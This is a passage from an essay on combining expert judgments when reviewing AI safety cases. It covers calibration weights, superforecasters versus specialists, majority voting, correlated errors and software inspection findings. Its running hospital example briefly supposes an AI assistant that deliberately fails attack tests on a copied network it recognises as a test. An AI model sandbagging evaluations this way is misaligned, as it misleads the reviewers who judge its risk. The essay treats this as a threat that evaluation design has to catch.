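Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued in 2015 that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They estimated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. If the overconfident reviewer in the table had answered only ten questions, with the same proportion of misses, they would have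 scored 0.10 for calibration instead of 0.006 and passed a cut-off of 0.05.

Defenders of the model can answer that it only has to produce better weights on average, which the tests on held-out questions measure. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* makes this argument about a study of the ice sheets, citing a separate analysis of 62 studies that tried every way of dividing the seed questions. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the weights are noise, but it doesn't show that the model ranks any particular expert correctly.

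Calleo also points out that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. If something unusual affected several of the answers, even perfectly calibrated experts will miss those questions together. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should have failed. In three real studies with related questions, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

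Adding more questions of the same sort helps less and less. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set is worth at most about 15 independent questions, however many it contains. Twenty seed questions about AI test scores in a single year would have this weakness, because they would all depend on how fast AI improved that year.

Calleo's correction depends on how one models the relation between the questions, and a different model can change the conclusions about individual experts. Calleo also cites earlier critics, who objected that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions. They also noted that the calibration score isn't a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which experts always do best, on average, by stating their honest beliefs.

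### Forecasters or specialists?

Superforecasters have much longer records than a dozen seed questions can provide. They have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so, and are usually generalists. For a question about AI, an organisation could turn to them or to people who know the technology.

A track record can be very useful when the new questions resemble the old ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by an insignificant 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08. For the previous round, *FutureEval spring results* reports that the organisers chose the ten by their rank on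 separate questions that only AI systems answered. This selection used many recent questions of the same type.

The best comparison for long-range questions about technology comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about dangers to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

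On AI, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, though not well. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists had given the actual result an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

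But the specialists did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists may have understood AI better, or they may have expected all technology to advance faster, which turned out to be right for AI.

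A biology experiment supports the second explanation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half the novices could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which lacked their usual safeguards.

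Here is how the specialists' forecasts compared with those of the superforecasters in the tournament and the laboratory trial:

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
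| Novices who complete the tasks with the internet only | 8% | 30% (virologists) | 6.6% |
| Novices who complete the tasks with AI as well | 16% | 40% (virologists) | 5.2% |

In every row, the specialists expected more success than the superforecasters and were less accurate. The biosecurity experts' forecasts for the trial lay between those of the other two groups. The groups in the trial were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. Still, of the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Practical knowledge of laboratory work did not guarantee a good estimate of how novices would do.

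Both groups can also fail to predict something that is only months away. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that a model from OpenAI had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

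This error mattered for the participants' estimate of the danger. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them, so a developer who took 0.3% as the panel's verdict would have relied on a figure five times lower than the specialists' estimate for the actual situation. A reviewer who knew only the current test result could have corrected the panel without being an unusually good forecaster.

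Specialists have tended to be more accurate in more recent forecasts of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

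The experts were sometimes wrong by decades. More than 1,000 published AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. They presumably knew more than anyone else about unreleased models. But they also benefit from high expectations, and in a safety case review they would be judging their own products. The group with the best record of forecasting AI progress may therefore be unsuitable for judging whether AI is safe. Todd's comparison is also less controlled than a forecasting tournament, since it draws on several surveys with different questions, and Todd was one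 of the forecasters.

Being right about one aspect of AI doesn't guarantee being right about another. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were mostly early in their careers, and their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were very close on some benchmarks. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

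Cotra was already known for forecasting AI, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Their results suggest that a good reputation somewhat predicts performance, although Epoch AI may have named them because they did well.

Generalists can also learn from events. In its regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06 over the same period.

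These results give no general reason to prefer either group when choosing reviewers. The gap between the groups in the tournament was tiny compared with the benefit of combining forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Even the median did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend, so it may be worth showing a panel that extrapolation before its members make their estimates.

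### When the record comes from older problems

Seed questions and tournament scores help pick a reviewer only if people who did well on old questions also do well on the new one. Participants in the tournament forecast both near-term events and long-term risks to humanity, and the correlations between their short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero. Agreement among the most accurate forecasters that a certain risk was high would have been a reason to believe them. But they were about as divided as the least accurate, so knowing who they were did not help settle who was right.

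Parry and colleagues found something similar. Across all their forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 was 0.3%. Among the 15 who had predicted the laboratory trial best, it was 0.18%. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among those 15, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Before the AI results were in, it was easier to argue for following the track record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to specialists' higher ones, partly because superforecasters had done better than academics in a survey on economic development programmes, which asked for the range of likely effects two to nine years ahead. The paper called this evidence scant and acknowledged that development programmes are very different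 from catastrophes over the next century. The superforecasters' later errors on AI make it harder to treat one track record as a guide to all long-range questions, though they don't show that the biology estimates were wrong.

More tournaments will not easily solve this, because feedback on existential risks comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). The same problem now affects AI forecasters. They match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody yet knows how much of that skill carries over to unusual ones (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

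An organisation can at least choose seed questions that are closer to the decision. Before the developer of the hospital assistant runs its next round of tests, each reviewer could predict how many disguised requests the filter will block, and how often the assistant will succeed if it has a week instead of an hour. The results would arrive within weeks and concern the system under review. Comparing them with the predictions would give some evidence about who understands the filter and the assistant's abilities.

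Reviewers' records of predicting test results would be much weaker evidence of who can estimate how many criminals will try to use the AI system. A reviewer who predicted every test result correctly might have no idea whether the number is nearer 50 or 5,000. Anyone who applies weights based on the test predictions to estimates of criminal use has to judge how similar the two kinds of question are, and there may be no record to check that judgment against.

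## How many reviewers, and how different their errors

An organisation that can't tell which reviewer is best can still combine everyone's answers, using a vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for numbers. Whether this beats following the best reviewer depends on how much weaker the others are and how often they all make the same mistake.

### When a vote beats the best member

Take three reviewers who vote independently, the best of whom is right 80% of the time. A majority vote overrules that person only when both of the others disagree. This helps when the best reviewer is wrong and the other two are right, and hurts when it is the other way round:

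| Accuracy of the three | Vote corrects the best member | Vote overrules the best member's right answer | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 | 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 | 0.744 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 | 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 | 0.826 |

The first panel would do better to follow its best member, and the second would do better to vote. The two methods do equally well when the two weaker reviewers are each right two-thirds of the time.

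The same comparison leads to the log-odds weights, ln(p / (1 − p)), mentioned earlier. Suppose the two answers are equally likely before the vote, and the best reviewer in the first panel votes yes while the others vote no. If yes is correct, the chance of seeing these votes is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If no is correct, it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. Yes is therefore more likely, even though the majority voted no.

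In general, each yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is correct by p / (1 − p), and each no vote divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a panel can give each member a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)) and choose the side with the larger total. In the first panel, the best member's weight is 1.386 and the other two members' weights total 0.811, so the best member decides. In the second, the other two members' weights total 1.695, so together they can overrule the best member.

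Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out three assumptions behind this rule: members err independently, the organisation knows how accurate each of them is, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The last assumption is easy to relax if there are past cases, but a new kind of system has none. If nine out of ten similar systems had turned out to be safe, the panel would add ln 9, or about 2.2, to the total for "safe".

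Whether one person should decide alone also depends on everyone else's skill. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) give the example of a panel whose members are right 70%, 60% and 55% of the time. The first member should decide every question alone, but if the weakest member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule.

### When skill is uncertain

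Log-odds weights can be badly wrong when they are estimated from a short test. A reviewer who gets ten out of ten has an observed accuracy of 100%, and so gets an infinite weight and can overrule any number of colleagues. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half. This gives a perfect score a weight of 0.5 and seven out of ten a weight of 0.2, but it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

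Another solution is to combine the test score with an assumption about how skill varies. If every level of accuracy was equally plausible before the test, someone who gets ten out of ten should count as about 92% accurate, with a log-odds weight of 2.4, and someone who gets seven should count as about 67% accurate, with a weight of 0.7.

Even imprecise weights can help a panel with some very poor judges. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) adds random error to the weights and concludes that they can still correct for almost any mix of incompetent voters. This is partly because a voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. An organisation would need a lot of evidence before treating a reviewer this way. Weighting matters less when all members are reasonably competent. Grofman and colleagues report, from unpublished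 work, that the best possible weights don't improve much on a simple majority, especially in large groups.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) tests majority voting against the member identified beforehand as the most accurate. It uses the judgments of 13 chiropractors and radiologists who had each examined the same 300 X-rays of the lower back. For every possible group of three, the researchers used 70% of the images to find the most accurate member and to measure how much the three differed in skill. They then compared that member with the group's majority vote on the remaining images. The majority vote was more accurate only when the three members were similarly skilled.

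An earlier study, also led by Kurvers, found this pattern in more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. These results match the arithmetic for the two panels above. But the researchers had 210 X-rays with known answers for choosing each group's best member, far more known cases than anyone is likely to have for comparing reviewers of a new AI system.

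### What each extra reviewer adds

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows (the Condorcet jury theorem). Grofman and colleagues note that 13 voters who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority more than 99% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse, as with the hard question described earlier.

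New members can improve a vote even if they are weaker than the existing ones. Three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. Adding two who are right 65% of the time raises this to 81%, while adding two who are right 55% of the time lowers it to 75%. In this example, the two new members improve the vote only if each is right more than about 60% of the time.

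For numerical estimates, suppose n reviewers are equally good and unbiased, each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The error of the average is the sum of their errors divided by n. The variance of that sum consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

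The results below are shares of a single reviewer's error variance:

| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reviewers' judgments reduces the error variance to 0.6 times that of a single reviewer, and no number of reviewers can get it below 0.5 times. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so five reviewers make it 23% smaller and an unlimited number would make it 29% smaller.

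Averaging the estimates of n reviewers achieves 1 − 1/n of the possible reduction in error variance, however correlated their errors are. Three reviewers achieve two-thirds of it, five 80% and ten 90%. This suggests a panel of three to five for an estimate, although finding faults may take more.

Adding doctors to a vote or a combined diagnosis shows similar diminishing returns. In the X-ray study, the largest gain came with the move from one rater to three. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) merged doctors' separate diagnoses of online cases into ranked lists. The Harvard Gazette reports that accuracy was 62.5% for one doctor, 75.1% for two and 85.6% for nine, so the second doctor added more than the next seven together. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the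 specialists' own fields.

A panel's average judgment can be worse than its best member's if the other members are much less accurate, and correlated errors make this more likely. If two reviewers' errors are independent, their average beats the better reviewer as long as the other's typical error is less than 73% larger. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 30%, and with 0.8 it falls to 11%. When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, an organisation that knows who is best has a stronger case for following that person.

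### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 1,000 criminals will try to misuse an AI assistant and two reviewers guess 600 and 1,200, their errors are 400 and 200, but their average is off by only 100. If they guess 600 and 800, their errors are still 400 and 200, but both guesses are too low, so their average is off by 300. That is no better, on average, than picking one of the two reviewers at random.

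Experts often err in the same direction. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, studied 28 expert panels that had answered seed questions. They recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the true value, then calculated the correlation between experts. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a nuclear accident, and 0.32 among five investment managers who estimated office rents.

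On 10 of the 23 seed questions about radioactive material, all eight middle estimates were on the same side of the true value, so no weighted average of them could have equaled it. If the experts had erred independently, with the same individual tendencies to guess high or low, this would have happened on fewer than one of the 23 questions on average.

Kallen and Cooke found statistically significant dependence in only about half of the panels, fewer than they thought many people would have expected. But panels with more seed questions were more likely to show it, so the shorter tests may have missed it. A short test of a safety panel could easily miss it too.

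Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express such dependence as the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Under the formula above, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.55 are about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. This is only a rough guide to the nuclear panel, because Kallen and Cooke measured the direction of the errors but not their size.

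Close agreement can therefore give a panel too much confidence. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, the opinions of ten similar experts may carry only as much information as two or three independent ones, and the spread of their predictions may greatly understate the uncertainty. If five reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a margin of error calculated from the spread of their estimates as if they were independent will typically be about two and a half times too small.

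A shared influence can reduce the accuracy of a vote even more. In a model that Grofman and colleagues describe, each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when voting independently, and each of the others has a 20% chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, only about 48% of a large group votes correctly, so the majority is wrong too. A very large group is therefore no more accurate than the leader. Copying lowers the accuracy of a panel of five less, from 68% to 65%, because a small panel gains less from independent voting.

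*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this kind of model into ordinary correlations. In the example, the correlation between the votes of any two followers is 0.2², or 0.04. An organisation that checked its reviewers in pairs would see almost no dependence, even though one person effectively decided the outcome.

Votes can depend on each other even when nobody copies a leader. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) also lists shared information and common cues among the causes. Safety case reviewers who trained together may have learned to trust the same tests, and a developer's employees may have heard the same arguments for why its system is safe. Even reviewers with nothing else in common will all read the developer's file. If the assistant deliberately failed its 40 attempts on the copied hospital network, everyone who takes those failures at face value will underestimate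 the danger.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. If they all tend to underestimate a risk by b, the expected squared error of their average is b² plus the variance given by the formula above. Adding reviewers reduces the variance but leaves b² unchanged.

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in the same direction, which pooling cannot correct. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Pooling the three groups' forecasts would have produced one that was much too low, because all three averages were too low.

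Changing the question can sometimes remove a bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons and colleagues (2011) studied people who predicted sports results against a point spread, a handicap that the favourite has to overcome. The crowd's choices were biased, and the bias grew over time. When people estimated the point difference instead, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. For a safety case, it may help to ask reviewers how many disguised requests will get past a filter before asking whether the filter is good enough, though the sports study doesn't show that this would work.

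### Choosing a small group

An organisation with some evidence about skill can average only its better judges. Mannes and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates, from nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 forecasts by economists between 1969 and 2009. For each new question, they ranked people by their accuracy on earlier ones. The figures below are average errors, where 1 is the error of the average member:

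| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person with the best record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average the top few (mean result for groups of 2 to 10) | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Averaging everyone's judgments clearly beat following the person with the best record, and did so for all six economic indicators. The small groups did slightly better than the average of everyone, but the difference could be due to chance. Averaging reduced errors less for the economists than for the laboratory participants, perhaps because economists rely on much of the same data. Mannes and colleagues recommended averaging about five judges in the final version of their study, which covered 90 data sets.

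Many people underestimate averaging. When Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters whose typical errors ranged from 10 to 50, 67 of 96 people thought averaging the five forecasts would give an error of 30, the same as the average forecaster's. In another experiment, 80 students used the forecasts of 11 economists over 24 periods. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Always using the average would have beaten eight of the 11 economists, and only 16 of the 80 students did better than this strategy.

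To select a small group, an organisation needs a record that predicts future accuracy well enough to identify the better judges, though not necessarily the best one. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) recommends small, select groups for forecasting where such records exist. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* finds that they beat larger crowds in fantasy soccer, which has millions of players and plenty of past scores. Jack Soll, one of Mannes's co-authors, says in the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the method is meant for cases where one could ask 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. If only six people are qualified to review a safety case and nobody knows how accurate each of them is, there is little reason to leave any of them out of the average.

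With so few candidates, choosing whom to add may matter more than choosing whom to drop. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' estimates has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member picked at random. The random pick can be weighted towards skilled members, which makes the test harder to pass. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than trying to pick the single best member, even if everyone is biased, unless the best member can be identified with certainty. An organisation can use equal weights without knowing anyone's skill, but finding the best weights requires knowing each person's bias and typical error, and how everyone's errors correlate.

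They also found that the most valuable new member is someone whose errors tend to run opposite to everyone else's, and that this can be worth some loss of skill. Even independent errors help a lot. If five equally good reviewers have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the average of their judgments has an error variance of 0.60. Adding a sixth reviewer like the others reduces it to 0.58, while adding an equally good one with independent errors reduces it to 0.44, or to 0.47 if that reviewer's own error variance is twice the others'.

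The organisation will rarely have enough seed questions to measure these correlations, so it has to guess them from where people trained, who employs them and what evidence they use. In the hospital example, a sixth reviewer who tests the assistant on a different network may add more than a reviewer with better credentials who reads only the developer's file.

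## How expert panels do when they review new technical work

Reviewers searching for faults can combine everything they find into one list without deciding whose judgment to follow. The list will contain at least as many real faults as the best member found alone, and more if other members found real faults that the best member missed. It will also include everything that any reviewer mistook for a fault.

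### How much a pooled search finds

If n reviewers search independently and each has a chance d of spotting a given fault, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so the panel catches it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for "truth wins". Five reviewers with a 30% chance each catch the fault with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Even three of them catch it 66% of the time, which is better than one excellent reviewer with a 60% chance.

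This assumes that every fault is equally easy to spot. If some faults are hard for everyone, the same five people find much less, even though each of them still finds 30% of the faults on average:

| What each reviewer spots | Share of faults the five find together |
|---|---|
| 30% of every kind of fault | 83% |
| 55% of the easier half, 5% of the harder half | 60% |
| 60% of the easier half, none of the harder half | 49% |
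| 90% of the faults in their own specialty (a fifth of the total), 15% of the rest | 95% |

In the second row, the panel is only as good as the excellent reviewer. In the third, reviewers who share the same blind spot can't find more than half the faults, however many are added. The excellent reviewer finds 60% overall, so they must find at least a fifth of the harder half. In the last row, by contrast, each reviewer is good at something the others are bad at, and the panel misses very little.

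False alarms add up too. Suppose a safety case contains 20 faults, and each of the five reviewers reports six of them and six false alarms. If all faults are equally easy to spot and no two people raise the same false alarm, the pooled list has about 17 real faults and 30 false alarms, so only 36% of it is right, compared with half of each person's report. If the panel dropped everything that only one person reported, it would remove every false alarm but keep only about nine real faults, fewer than the 12 the excellent reviewer would find.

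### Inspection meetings

Since the 1970s, software companies have inspected designs and code by having several people read them, usually alone at first, and then meet to go through them together. In 1993, Lawrence Votta of AT&T studied a set of design inspections and found that, on average, reviewers discovered only about 5% of the faults in the meeting and already knew about the rest.

A larger study at the same company seemed to contradict this. Porter et al., in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed professional developers for 18 months and found that 30% of the defects first came up in meetings. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, reports that many of these meetings found nothing new, while in some, up to 80% of the defects were new.

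McCarthy and colleagues went back to the field notes for an explanation. Some developers used their time alone to search for faults, while others used it only to get to know the code and then searched for faults in the meeting. Where the notes were detailed enough to tell, only 30% of the new faults found in meetings came from a visible discussion. Perhaps people found more faults in meetings simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

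To test this, McCarthy and colleagues had 21 graduate students inspect specifications for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control, which contained 42 and 26 known faults. The students worked in teams of three and had two sessions of up to two and a half hours:

| First session | Second session | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |
| Search alone | Team meeting | 23% |
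| Read alone, without recording faults | Team meeting | 19% |

These averages come from only 13 inspections by seven teams. But *What Makes Inspections Work?*, by Porter and Votta, reports that the result held up when the researchers added 27 professional developers. Inspections without meetings still found more faults, because people discovered more new ones when they worked alone for a second session than when they met. The researchers also checked whether meetings were better at finding particular faults, and found no evidence that they were.

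Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran a separate experiment with 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they reduced false alarms, and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson (1997), in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, reanalysed both experiments in a common framework and found many similarities between the results.

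### Faults that meetings lose

Meetings can also lose faults that someone found while working alone. These faults never reach the team's report, perhaps because the others talk that person out of them or because the person can't reconstruct the problem. In an experiment with professional developers, meetings added about 5% of the known faults and lost about 7%.

Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001), in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, used more than 100 undergraduates to compare real teams with nominal ones, whose members' lists the researchers merged without a meeting. The nominal teams found more faults. Most of the faults that the real teams lost had been on only one member's list. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, a study of 31 teams, likewise found that a fault was less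 likely to be lost if more people had found it before the meeting. Teams that put more effort into their meetings found more new faults there, but on average the losses still outweighed the gains, for both minor and severe faults.

This resembles "truth-supported wins", where a right answer usually needs a second supporter to be adopted. It is a serious problem for a safety review. If only one reviewer understands how an AI assistant might recognise that a hospital network is a copy, no other reviewer will list that fault, and the panel is most likely to drop it at the meeting.

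Merged lists look better in these comparisons partly because they still include false alarms. In the field study by Porter et al., only 13% of the issues reviewers wrote down before the meeting were true defects. Most of the rest concerned readability or coding style, or needed no change. The meetings removed about a quarter of what each reviewer had reported, so the code's author still had many minor points to deal with.

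For software, that mostly wastes time. For a safety case, it might be better to keep every reported fault on the list until somebody has checked it, and to use meetings for faults whose status is still unclear. The inspection experiments don't test this arrangement, but they suggest that finding faults and filtering them should be separate steps.

### Who searches, and for what

Porter et al. also randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code. Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two did. This is surprising because the reviewers rarely found the same defects. Under the formula above, so little overlap means that each reviewer finds only a small share of the defects, so doubling the number of reviewers should nearly double the number of defects found.

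The researchers point out that bigger teams did not find more new issues in their meetings and dropped more of the issues members had reported, possibly including true defects. The result could also be due to chance, because only 13 inspections used a single team of four and some pieces of code have many more defects than others. I wouldn't use it to argue for a panel of two on a safety case, where missing a fault matters much more than saving a reviewer's time.

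Who the reviewers are seems to matter more than how the review is organised. Porter and Votta report that the code's size and function and the choice of reviewers together explained half the variation in how many defects inspections found, while the way the inspection was organised explained 3%. Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, drew on the theory of group performance and identified individual expertise as the main factor in how effective reviews are.

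Giving reviewers different things to look for also helps. In another experiment that Porter and Votta describe, some reviewers searched as they liked, some used a general checklist, and some followed a detailed procedure for one class of fault, with a different class for each team member. Among professionals, teams using the detailed procedures found 38% of the known faults, compared with 21% for the other teams. Reviewers who used the checklist did no better than those who searched as they liked. Those who followed a procedure were better at finding their own class of fault and no worse at finding others.

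This resembles the panel of specialists in the table above. For the hospital assistant, one reviewer could check whether the 40 failed attacks were a fair test, another could look for ways around the filter, and a third could examine how the company estimated a yearly risk from its results.

### Estimating how many faults remain

A long list of faults may mean the reviewers searched well, or that the safety case has many faults. Software researchers have tried to tell these two explanations apart with capture-recapture, a method from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many of the marked ones appear in a second catch.

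Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's faults. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, then those 10 are half the total, so there are about 20. In general, if the two lists have n₁ and n₂ faults and share m, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen.

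Small changes in the overlap make a big difference. With five faults in common, the estimate would be 24 faults with 7 unseen, and with seven in common, about 17 with 2 unseen. The method also depends on several assumptions that reviews can easily break:

| Assumption | How a review can break it | Error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers search independently | They exchange hints | Too low |
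| | They divide the document between them | Too high |
| Every fault is equally easy to find | Both reviewers find the obvious ones | Too low |
| Both reviewers examine the same thing | The developer repairs the first reviewer's faults before the second starts | Too high |
| Both lists contain only real faults | Each reviewer adds false alarms of their own | Too high |

Assuming that all faults are equally easy to find is especially dangerous in a safety review. Suppose there are 30 faults, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting each of 15 easy ones and a 10% chance of spotting each of 15 hard ones. Each will find about 12, with 7 or 8 in common. The formula then estimates about 19 faults in total, with 3 unseen, when 13 or 14 are actually unseen. Faults that neither reviewer could ever spot don't affect the estimate, so the two lists would be the same if the safety case contained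 another 20 of them.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates tended to be lower than the known number of defects, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, the paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be easier to find than others.

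*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that broken assumptions lead to estimates that are too low, and proposed correcting them using past experience. This is hard for the first safety case of its kind. Porter et al. tried to estimate the total number of defects in their field study and failed. One likely reason is that their reviewers rarely found the same defects, and the formula gives no estimate when two reviewers' lists have nothing in common. Giving each reviewer a different specialty helps a panel find faults but makes this overlap even rarer.

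The method may still help an organisation decide whether to search again. El Emam and Laitenberger found that even with two inspectors, a version that allows for their different abilities leads to better decisions than never reinspecting a document. But *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that the field still needed experience from practical use. I would treat a high estimate as a good reason to keep looking, and a low one as very weak evidence that the search is finished.

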